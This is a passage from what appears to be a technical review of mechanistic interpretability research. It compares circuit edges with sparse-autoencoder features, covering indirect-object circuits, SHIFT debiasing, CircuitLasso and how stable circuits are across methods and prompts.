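The explanation is less certain than the measured difference because it comes from two typical circuits, in which one language model labelled the signals and another helped pick out the main paths. A stronger test would replace the signals at head (9,9) on a BABA prompt with those from an ABBA prompt and check whether the head's attention moves to the wrong name.

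The circuits for the two name orders still have a lot in common. In both, five MLP layers mark the correct name as a proper noun, which increases the attention it receives from head (9,9). Head (5,9) receives almost identical signals in the two circuits. The signals on the query side of head (3,2) in the BABA circuit also closely match those of a different head, (4,7), in the ABBA circuit. Comparing only which heads are present would therefore miss the difference at head (9,9) and overstate the difference between heads (3,2) and (4,7).

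### One task, several circuits

Researchers who describe a whole task with one circuit assume that the model solves the task in much the same way each time. To test this, Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect-object prompts, 100 for each combination of two name orders and 15 wordings. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. They then calculated the distance between every pair of circuits as 1 minus their Jaccard similarity, and grouped the most similar circuits together.

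The groups differed between models. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording had little effect. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups based on wording instead. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits separated partly by name order, but several groups mixed both orders and different wordings. A circuit found in one model is therefore a poor guide to which prompt changes will alter the circuit in another.

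The researchers repeated the grouping with three ways of describing a circuit:

| Description | What it records | Possible items in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Which heads and MLP layers take part | 156 |
| Edges | Which of these are connected | 10,296 |
| Edges with content | The connections and the singular direction each one uses | 658,944 |

Suppose two circuits have the same four edges, but only one edge uses the same singular direction in both. The distance between the circuits is 0 if we compare only their nodes or edges. If we also compare the direction each edge uses, they share one of seven distinct edge-direction pairs, so the distance is 6/7, or about 0.86.

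The groups matched the name orders and wordings better when they were based on edges than on nodes, and best when they also used the edges' feature-like content. The connections therefore carried information that a list of components did not. Franco and colleagues show this trend in plots but give no numerical measure of how well the groups separate.

Prompts in different groups can still share most of a mechanism. In Pythia, prompts about people "working at" a place and prompts about people "commuting to" one fall into different groups, but typical circuits from the two groups are highly similar. The main difference is that "commuting to" introduces an extra "to". Head (4,5) responds to the repeated word by marking the last "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. This adds a step to a largely shared mechanism, whereas head (9,9) in GPT-2 small seems to identify the right name in two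 different ways.

These groups can also cause problems for methods that average over a whole task. If a head receives opposing signals on two kinds of prompt, averaging will partly cancel them. The resulting circuit might include the right head but be misleading about why it attended to the name. Tracing prompts separately and grouping them afterwards avoids this, and the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which differences matter.

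### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese, which gave them 800 prompts in four languages. mGPT, a multilingual model, used mostly the same heads and MLP layers for all four. When the researchers included the content of the edges, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so some signals seem to be shared between languages and others specific to one. Gemma-2 2B also used mostly the same components for all four languages, but its circuits grouped by language and not by name order.

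Spanish and Portuguese circuits overlapped more than those of other languages. To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers compared the average distance between circuits with published measures of how different the languages are. In mGPT, the correlations were 0.83 with differences in syntax and 0.88 with distance in the languages' family tree. In Gemma, they were 0.80 and 0.84.

These correlations are high, but four languages make only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them. The researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive because there are so few pairs. Of the six kinds of linguistic distance they tried, the other four showed no significant correlation in Gemma. Even if the pattern holds, related languages share vocabulary as well as grammar, so some of the similarity between circuits may come from similar words rather than a similar way of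 identifying the name.

A translation example shows more directly how another language can change the connections a model uses. Gemma-2 2B completes "Marie m'a donné un livre et une" with "carte" ("card") about 8% of the time. When the English sentence "Mary gave me a book and a card" comes first, the probability rises to 99%. The trace for "carte" then includes two heads that attend from "une" to the English word "card". The trace for the runner-up answer, "lettre" ("letter"), on the same prompt does not include these connections. Many of the other signals match those in a circuit for the English sentence alone.

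### Are usage modes only finer features?

One could object that these findings are about features. Head (9,9) is a large component with 64 pairs of singular directions. If the signal for the second item in a pair and the signal for repeated structure are two different features, then saying that the head has two usage modes may only mean that different features were active on the two prompts. A detailed enough catalogue of features would then make the concept of usage modes unnecessary.

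Studies that look inside single heads give this objection some support. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the matrices of GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers into singular directions. They then trained a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each direction, to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few directions as possible. The training minimised

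$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_M) + \lambda \sum_r m_r$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_M$ are from the original predictions $p$, $m_r$ is the mask value for direction $r$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours a small number of directions. For the indirect-object task, keeping about 9% of the directions reduced accuracy from 79% to 70%. The selected directions preserved the original predictions much better than random ones or those with the largest singular values, so the task seems to depend on a limited number of particular directions.

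Ahmad and colleagues then examined head (9,6), another important head for this task. One of its singular directions separates people's names (average value 3.52) from actions such as "went" and "gave" (average −4.44). A second direction responds strongly to names, often more at the first mention than later. A third responds almost exclusively to the first token of the text, and similar directions appear in other heads. Each direction has an understandable role, so calling the whole head a name mover combines several functions that a finer description could separate.

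The evidence for these roles is mainly which tokens produce high or low values, and this does not show how each direction affects the answer. The evidence of an effect is better in a pronoun task, where Ahmad and colleagues found separate directions for "he" and "she". Changing the strength of these directions flipped the model's prediction every time.

Singular value decomposition is a purely mathematical way of splitting up a matrix, so the singular directions it produces need not match features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, use a small artificial model to explain why they can match. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its single head had to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the query and another at the key. After training, the head's matrix had only one large singular value, and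 the corresponding directions matched the two features.

This happens because the head has to give a high score to one pair of features and low scores to the rest. The researchers prove that, under simplified conditions, the trained matrix contains a single pair of singular directions:

$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}x, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1}y$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two features, and the matrices $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how all the features at the query and key are spread over the available dimensions. If the features are spread evenly, these matrices only rescale the vectors, and $u$ and $v$ point exactly along $x$ and $y$. If the features are spread unevenly, $u$ and $v$ may point only approximately along $x$ and $y$.

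The match also held in a larger version, where the head had to respond to 20 pairs among 100 features. Singular directions are always at right angles, so the match was possible only because the model learned to store the relevant features at right angles too. The researchers gave each pair a different importance, which helps identify the directions. When several singular values are equal, their directions are not unique, and a decomposition could return mixtures of the features. The study also reports indirect evidence of alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia, where the true features are unknown.

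Together, these results make it plausible that many signals are features, and that some apparent usage modes of a head are separate functions of its singular directions. The objection is less convincing about how features combine. A query-side singular direction has an effect only through its key-side partner, and the head's QK matrix determines which directions are partners. A catalogue could describe "second item in a pair" perfectly without showing that head (9,9) compares that feature at "to" with the same feature at "Kelly". Someone could calculate this connection from the feature's vector and the QK matrix, but they would then be calculating an edge.

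Knowing which features are active also doesn't tell us which ones a head relies on. Suppose a "proper noun" signal adds 2 to the score of both names, and a "second item" signal adds 2 only to the score of "Kelly". Both signals are active at "Kelly", but only the second gives it an advantage over "Jack". If "Kelly" were competing mainly with the other words in the prompt, the first signal would matter too. The same two features are active in either case, so a finer catalogue of features would not show the difference.

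## Does knowing the edges predict or change behaviour better than knowing the features?

Researchers use circuits to reproduce a behaviour with a small part of a model, to predict what an intervention will do, and to edit the model. Edges could help with one of these uses but not another. To measure what edges add, one would compare a circuit with a list of its features or components alone. Many published tests instead compare features with neurons, or one method of finding edges with another.

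### Reproducing a behaviour from a few features

The method in *Sparse Feature Circuits* selects nodes and edges separately. The candidate nodes are the SAE features of Pythia-70M, a very small model, along with the SAEs' reconstruction errors. A node's importance is its indirect effect, the change in the metric $m$ on the clean prompt when the node $a$ alone takes its value from the contrasting prompt:

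$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The method estimates these effects from gradients at ten points between the two values. It keeps the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, then scores the edges in a similar way and keeps those above a second threshold.

The researchers tested the circuits on four kinds of subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "do" and "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". They measured faithfulness as

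$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's score, $m(C)$ is the score when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when all nodes are. If these scores are 3, 2.5 and 1, the faithfulness is $(2.5 - 1)/(3 - 1) = 0.75$.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because each error node contains a whole vector of unexplained activity, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. In the opposite test, which ablated the circuit and kept the rest, removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, while the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons.

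Neither test involves the edges. The value of $m(C)$ depends only on which nodes stay in the model, so erasing every edge from the diagram wouldn't change the score. The results are good evidence that features are better units than neurons, but they don't show that the connections between features matter.

The edges did help the researchers interpret the circuits. In an 86-node circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, they identified two routes. In one, features for the main noun's grammatical number (singular or plural) promote matching verb forms in general. In the other, features that detect the start of the clause help move the noun's number to the end of it. A list of feature labels would include the clause detectors but would not show their part in moving the number. However, this circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, and that score can't show whether the two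 routes are separate.

In another case, most of the explanation came from the feature labels. The researchers grouped texts automatically by the model's internal activity, and one group contained texts where the next word is "to". In the circuit for that group, one feature promotes "to" after words such as "excited", and another promotes it after an object, as in "They asked us to". These two roles already suggest two mechanisms. The edges also show that the mechanisms stay partly separate all the way to the output.

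### Circuits made of edges, nodes or neurons

An experimenter can test edges directly by ablating connections instead of whole nodes. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* does this for components, giving each component $v$ a mixed input:

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} z_u \;+ \sum_{(u,v)\notin C} z'_u$$

Each edge in the circuit $C$ delivers its sender's output on the normal prompt, $z_u$, and every other edge delivers its sender's output on a corrupted prompt, $z'_u$.

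The study covers five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of its ten main tasks are "formal" and concern the form of language, such as giving the plural of the invented word "trult". The other five are "functional" and require knowledge or reasoning, such as recalling a capital city. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance, then did the same for nodes and for single neurons.

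The edge circuits contained between 0.71% and 3.00% of the edges on average, depending on the task, while the node circuits contained about 25% of the nodes. The researchers explain that keeping a node essentially means keeping all of its outgoing edges. But a share of edges is not directly comparable to a share of nodes. If a circuit keeps a quarter of the nodes and they are spread evenly, only about 6% of all edges have both ends in the circuit. The edge circuits are still smaller by that count, but by a much narrower margin. Neuron circuits kept about the same share of the model as node circuits, so using finer units did not by itself make the circuits sparser.

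The researchers mainly wanted to know whether formal tasks share a mechanism that functional tasks lack. They would have reached much the same conclusion about overlap from node circuits alone as from edge circuits. The median overlap between two tasks' edge circuits was 0.11, and formal tasks overlapped with each other only slightly more, at 0.15. Node circuits showed the same groupings, including a close match between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. Neuron circuits overlapped little for almost any pair of tasks.

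The edges were more informative in one respect. Every edge circuit included every MLP layer, so the tasks could be distinguished by how those layers were connected but not by which ones were involved. The study did not examine circuits of SAE features, so it does not show whether edges between features would add more information.

Edge circuits can also be very small in models that process images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and handles them much as a language model handles tokens. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the edges these models need to recognise a given class, such as zebras. They corrupted images by cutting out the object and filling in the background. Then they replaced each edge in turn with its value on the corrupted image, and permanently removed the edge if the replacement made little difference. In one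 image classifier, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges recognised their class almost perfectly. They had about a tenth as many edges as equally accurate circuits found by EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that the language study used to rank its edges.

Every method compared here uses edges, so the comparison doesn't show that edges are better than nodes. The accuracy score also covers only images of the target class, so a zebra circuit that output "zebra" for every image would get a perfect score. However, Żukowska and colleagues report that the combined circuits for two classes can distinguish those classes, which makes this failure less likely.

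### How many of the true edges do these methods find?

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still have the wrong edges. Researchers can check for this with InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers whose circuits are known. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CircuitLasso on InterpBench's 16 main synthetic cases.

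CircuitLasso finds edges without intervening on the model. It records the activity of many components and fits a linear regression that predicts later components from earlier ones:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \;\|X_{\text{later}} - A^{\top}X_{\text{earlier}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|A\|_1$$

The second term penalises large coefficients and drives most of them to zero. The rest become edges. CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and took a third of the time. On average, EAP-IG missed 1.65 true edges per case and added 0.54 false ones, while CircuitLasso missed 1.90 and added 0.44.

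Because the models contain only 3.3 true edges on average, these numbers mean that EAP-IG missed half of the true edges and CircuitLasso missed 57%. A different threshold for keeping edges would change the balance between missed and false edges, and the results may not carry over to large models. Still, an edge's absence from such a map is only weak evidence that the connection doesn't exist.

### Do shared edges predict shared effects?

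If two tasks use many of the same edges, ablating part of the model should affect both tasks similarly. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* makes it possible to check this, because it kept only one task's circuit, corrupted everything outside it, and measured how well the model could still do another task.

With edge circuits, the median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between a formal and a functional task it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which task supplied the circuit. These scores are low, but clustering the tasks by them put the formal tasks in a group of their own. That group had not been visible in the overlap of edges, so overlap was a poor guide to the intervention's effect.

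One reason is that overlap gives every edge the same weight. Suppose two circuits have ten edges each and share nine of them. If the tenth edge in one circuit carries whether the subject is singular or plural, the other circuit may fail completely at subject-verb agreement. Weighting the edges by importance would be the natural remedy. But the researchers found that weighted measures gave very similar scores for all pairs of circuits, probably because EAP-IG ranks edges better than it estimates the size of their effects.

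The node and neuron circuits separated formal from functional tasks more clearly than the edge circuits did, so this study does not support the idea that edges predict interventions better. It does not show that nodes predict them better either, because a circuit that keeps a quarter of the components may contain more of what any other task needs.

### An attempt to explain five predictions of GPT-2 small

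The researcher David describes a project to test whether edges between SAE features could fully explain a model's prediction. The project was a reaction to published circuit diagrams whose features seemed relevant but whose edges added little to his understanding. He and his collaborators applied the *Sparse Feature Circuits* method to GPT-2 small, using single prompts instead of contrasting pairs. They scored each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, kept the features with the largest scores in each part of each layer, and computed the edges between those features.

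David argues that in a real explanation every node and edge should add to the story. If the last feature before the output doesn't make sense of the answer, then the features leading up to it can't do so either. The team therefore looked at the top-scoring feature for each prompt and the tokens it promoted:

| Prompt | Model's top choice | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
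| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again" (95%) | Capitalized transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello" (9%) | Code |

The team judged that only the features for closing parentheses and for "question" matched the model's answers. They traced the strongest edges into those two features. In each case, two of the three upstream features had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were the same for both prompts, so they can hardly explain why the model chose a parenthesis for one prompt and "question" for the other.

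The scoring method may explain part of the failure. A feature that helps with almost any prediction will get a high score when researchers measure its effect on the loss for a single prompt. Using contrasting pairs, as in the agreement experiments, would screen out many such features. Unclear features also contributed to the failure, because researchers can learn little from an edge if the feature it starts from has no clear meaning.

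David thinks the problem is that ordinary SAEs approximate the model separately at each location, and that these local pieces cannot be joined into a full explanation. He points to cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic later used to show how Claude adds two-digit numbers. His explanation is plausible, but his team did not try cross-layer transcoders on the same five prompts, and Anthropic used a different model and far more features. Five prompts are also so few that, at the Anthropic team's estimated success rate of about a quarter, there would be no successes about 24% of the time.

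The features helped more with interventions than the edges did with explanation. In GPT-2 small, some sets of features keep the same meaning from layer to layer, such as a set for words beginning with "C". David reports that when the meaning of such a set was clear, ablating it changed the model's predictions in sensible ways.

### An edge from "eat" to "hunger"

An edge can be puzzling even when the features at both ends are easy to understand. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One path in the resulting circuit runs from a layer-8 feature for eating food and meals to a layer-9 feature for hunger and thirst, and then to a layer-10 feature for "ate" and "eat".

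The edge from hunger to eating makes causal sense, since people eat because they are hungry. The edge from eating to hunger reverses cause and effect. Yin and colleagues attribute the reversal to their assumption that edges follow the order of computation. The regression can only produce edges from earlier layers to later ones, so it could not have produced this one in the opposite direction.

The edge could still describe something real, because a model need not compute things in the order they happen in the world. For example, people get hungry before they eat, but a model could infer hunger from a mention of food.

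CircuitLasso can also find an edge between two features when neither influences the other, because it averages each feature's activity over all the tokens in a sentence. Suppose both features average 0.2 in sentences about meals and 0 in all others. Without the penalty term, a regression would give the edge a coefficient of 1, even if the features responded to different words and ablating one would leave the other unchanged. The researchers believe some of their edges are spurious in this way, including one from "hunger/thirst" to a feature for words ending in "-self". They warn against treating the coefficients as exact causal effects.

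To choose between these explanations, one would have to ablate the layer-8 eating feature and see whether the layer-9 hunger feature weakens, because the labels don't help. Yin and colleagues ablated edges to see how this affected the model's judgements of grammar, and they report that a small subset of edges, together with the features they connect, governs those judgements. This comes closer to testing edges than node ablation does, but it doesn't separate the edges' contribution from the features' or establish what any single edge means.

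### SHIFT: removing features from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* is best known for an edit called SHIFT, which changes what a classifier relies on. The classifier uses Pythia-70M's activations on a short biography to predict whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed in training by detecting gender. The researchers wanted to remove its reliance on gender without using any examples of male nurses or female professors.

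SHIFT first finds the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy, here 67 of them. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens whose probabilities change when it is ablated. The researchers judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including one that was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responds to "RN" and "nurse". They then set the 55 features to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the original biased data.

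They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy on gender is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. The last column gives the profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst:

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
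| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The edit worked very well. Features chosen by human judgement worked at least as well as features chosen automatically using the balanced data. Editing neurons worked much worse, even when they were chosen using that data, and the researchers could not have chosen them by hand because almost none were interpretable. In a separate exercise, people rated the interpretability of the most important features for this task at 81.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons.

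The edges played no part in the edit. The method selects features by their effect on the classifier, a person judges each one by its role, and the ablation removes its output everywhere. A ranked list of the same 67 features would have been enough. Edges might allow a more precise edit. Suppose a feature for "she" fed both the classifier's gender signal and a feature that tracks who a sentence is about. SHIFT would remove both connections, while cutting only the first would preserve the second use.

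Later results support the view that this edit doesn't need edges. Yin and colleagues compared SHIFT with their own version, which ranks the features in a single layer by how strongly a regression uses them to predict profession. A person then picks out the features related to gender, as in SHIFT. This version uses no edges between features at all. They also included two simpler methods. Sparse probing predicts profession from a small number of SAE features, and a concept bottleneck uses only the similarity of a text to chosen keywords such as "hospital" and "tenure". The accuracy on the worst group was:

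| Method | Pythia-70M (%) | Gemma-2-2B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Sparse probing | 70.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |

The single-layer version did about as well as SHIFT on all three models. It was much faster, taking 107 seconds instead of 908 on Gemma-2-9B, not counting the time a person spent examining features. Without retraining, both edits were far less effective on the Gemma models than the simpler methods. With retraining they caught up, but on the largest model all four methods scored within about a point of each other. SHIFT's clear advantage on Pythia-70M did not carry over to the larger models.

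### Steering a vision model along a circuit

The edit by Żukowska and colleagues did start from edges. They worked with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A person can fool CLIP with a *typographic attack*, which means adding a word such as "orange" to a picture of something else. The researchers compared images with and without the added word to find the circuit that carries the attack. For each sending component in that circuit, they calculated a direction $v$, the average difference in its normalised output between the two kinds of image. They then removed part of that direction from the component's output $h$:

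$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(0, c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

The number $c$ measures how much of the attack direction is present, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $c = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the edit removes half of that direction. If $c$ is negative, the edit changes nothing.

For large added text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. For text around the border, attack success fell from 39.5% to 3.1%, but accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 57.1% to 49.9%. These results use the steering strength that reduced attack success by 90%, so the size of that reduction partly reflects the choice of strength. The small loss of accuracy with large text is better evidence that the edit was well targeted.

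It is less clear that the edges were responsible for the steering's effect. Żukowska and colleagues describe the intervention as acting on edges, but their formula changes the sending component's output, which affects every later component that reads it. The circuit's edges therefore determined which components to edit, but the edit acted on nodes. Steering on random circuits of the same size did not have the same effect, so the choice of components mattered. Testing whether the edges improved that choice would require a comparison with steering the same number of components, chosen by their individual effects on the attack.

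## Do the two kinds of account survive a change of method, prompt or task?

Features and edges can complement each other only if both describe the model. An accurate account should therefore stay the same when only the method changes. If a circuit changes whenever a researcher uses a different scoring formula, its edges partly reflect the formula. Likewise, features that appear in one dictionary but not in another trained on the same data partly reflect the dictionary. An accurate account may still change with the prompt or task, because the model itself may then do something different.

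### How much edges depend on the method

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits change with the settings used to find them. One test used GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, in which the prompt mentions a year and the model should predict a later one. They varied five settings: how they resampled the prompts, how they combined an edge's scores across prompts, what they substituted for a removed edge's normal content, which formula they used to estimate an edge's effect, and how they pruned the graph. This produced 330 circuits.

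Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits. If each circuit had consisted of just 50 random edges, together they would have covered about 13,000. The circuits were much more alike in the edges they left out than in the edges they included. Of the 464 edges, 231 were in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 were in at least 30%, and very few were in nearly all of them. The researchers count 7 edges in over 80% of the circuits, although their list of the most frequent edges has only four above that level.

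The circuits' faithfulness varied much less than their structure. Méloux and colleagues measured faithfulness by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven combinations of settings gave errors between 10% and 14%, but the circuits' Jaccard similarity to the median circuit ranged from 0.04 to 1. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, six of seven combinations gave errors of 19% or 20%, with similarities from 0.09 to 1. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have little reason to prefer one of these circuits to another.

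Some of the other circuits in the study were too poor to be informative. For the indirect-object task, the seven circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct contained 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. A circuit's stability can also be uninformative. GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement were identical across 100 resampled datasets, but under most settings such a circuit had only one edge.

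The researchers also ablated edges one at a time in GPT-2 small to measure their exact effects on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. Ablation gives the exact effect for a given prompt and replacement value, so this variation is not measurement error. We would expect such variation if edges had different usage modes, but an edge could also do the same thing more strongly on some prompts. With a fast gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation itself added a lot of variation.

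Even drawing a new random sample from the same prompts changed the circuits. Across models and tasks, two such circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. It is surprising that resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, but resampling also produced worse circuits, which may explain part of the difference. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, their error was 66%, compared with about 15% for the other two methods. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its similarity under resampling is at least 0.8. GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuits reached 0.67.

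### Many circuits for one behaviour

A model might also contain several circuits that can each do the same job, in which case even a perfect method would have more than one right answer. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives deliberately. They trained a mask that decides which edges to keep, so that the kept edges perform the task, the rest of the model fails at it, and the circuit stays small. Having found one circuit $R$, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges:

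$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} p_e$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, $p_e$ measures how strongly the mask favours keeping edge $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the three aims above.

For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in the two. With all edges outside it set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name above the wrong one on every prompt. The researchers call the overlap close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. Pairs of circuits for eight other benchmark tasks overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

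Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times for the indirect-object task. The circuits used 7,382 different edges in total, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Those 11 edges look a lot like a common core, because they achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves and random circuits of this size would almost certainly have had no edge in common across all 20. Chen and colleagues, however, treat the small overlap as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

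The researchers narrowed these 11 edges to a chain of three, from the input to MLP layer 0, then to head (10,7), then to the output. The chain alone was 86.7% accurate. Removing it from the circuits they had found reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%, about chance. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they could not find a circuit with over 80% accuracy, so the chain seemed indispensable. However, when they separated the prompts by name order (ABBA and BABA), they found small, accurate circuits for each order that used none of the three edges.

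The researchers conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to produce a behaviour. To see why there might be many, suppose nine edges each add 1 to the correct name's lead, and the model needs a lead of only 3 to choose that name. Any three of the nine edges would then be enough, which gives 84 different circuits. The researchers prove a more general version of this argument under simplifying assumptions.

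The number of circuits for a task depends partly on what we require of them. Choosing between two names, as in the indirect-object task, is an easy test. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits for this task with another method, Edge Pruning. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when they trained only for the correct answer, and 34.0% when they required the circuits to match the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary. Much of the variety therefore seems to come from circuits that get the answer right without reproducing all of the model's other predictions.

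The two nearly separate circuits are also not independent copies. The researchers argue that both are active during normal operation, unlike *backup heads*, which stay mostly inactive until someone ablates the heads that normally perform the task. But when they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Since the full second circuit works with everything else switched off, either the 96 shared edges are essential to it or the model's other remaining edges interfere with it.

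### Consistency within a task and specificity to it

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the same circuit recurs across prompts for one task and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. They used six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. They defined a task's circuit $S$ as the units kept for at least half of its prompts.

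*Consistency* is the average share of a single prompt's circuit $C_i$ that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

*Specificity* compares the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 30 points on average, the specificity gap is 50 points.

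When the units were attention heads and MLP layers, the median reuse was 88.6%, but the average specificity gap was only 0.7 points. These circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but they overlap so much between tasks that removing the wrong task's circuit does about as much harm as removing the right one. Circuits of single MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, with a gap of 29.4 points, but their median reuse was only 3.9%.

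The researchers repeated the tests with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the specificity gap as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy:

| Unit | Reuse within a task | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Features therefore behaved much like neurons, though forming a circuit took only about a tenth as many of them. Reuse was similar with a dictionary four times larger on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

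The components in Gemma's circuits are highly consistent largely because most of them are MLP layers. The model has 234 components, so a 10% circuit has room for 24, and on average 20 or more of these were MLP layers for every task. Since Gemma has only 26 MLP layers, circuits that include most of them will be nearly the same for every prompt and task. The edge circuits discussed earlier also included every MLP layer, but their connections still differed between tasks. Li and Subramani selected only nodes, so their results do not show whether the edges between these components are more specific to a prompt or task.

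Low consistency is not always a fault in a feature account. For the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left Gemma's accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features for each prompt lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the recurring features describe the template, while those that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. This makes sense, since a feature for "Mary" can't help with a prompt about Alice and Bob. The model may connect and copy names in the same way across prompts, which a list of recurring features would miss.

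The researchers suggest that models may learn general-purpose operations and reuse them for many behaviours, so heavy overlap between the circuits for different tasks may not be a fault either. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task.

But changing the method also had a large effect, and in one comparison it changed the circuits more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani found circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which calculates gradients by different rules. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

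### Circuits for a single query

Circuits for one prompt avoid the problem of combining different prompts, but they have less data behind them. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, score how well such a circuit $C$ reproduces the model $M$ on a query $q$:

$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\!\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\;1\right)$$

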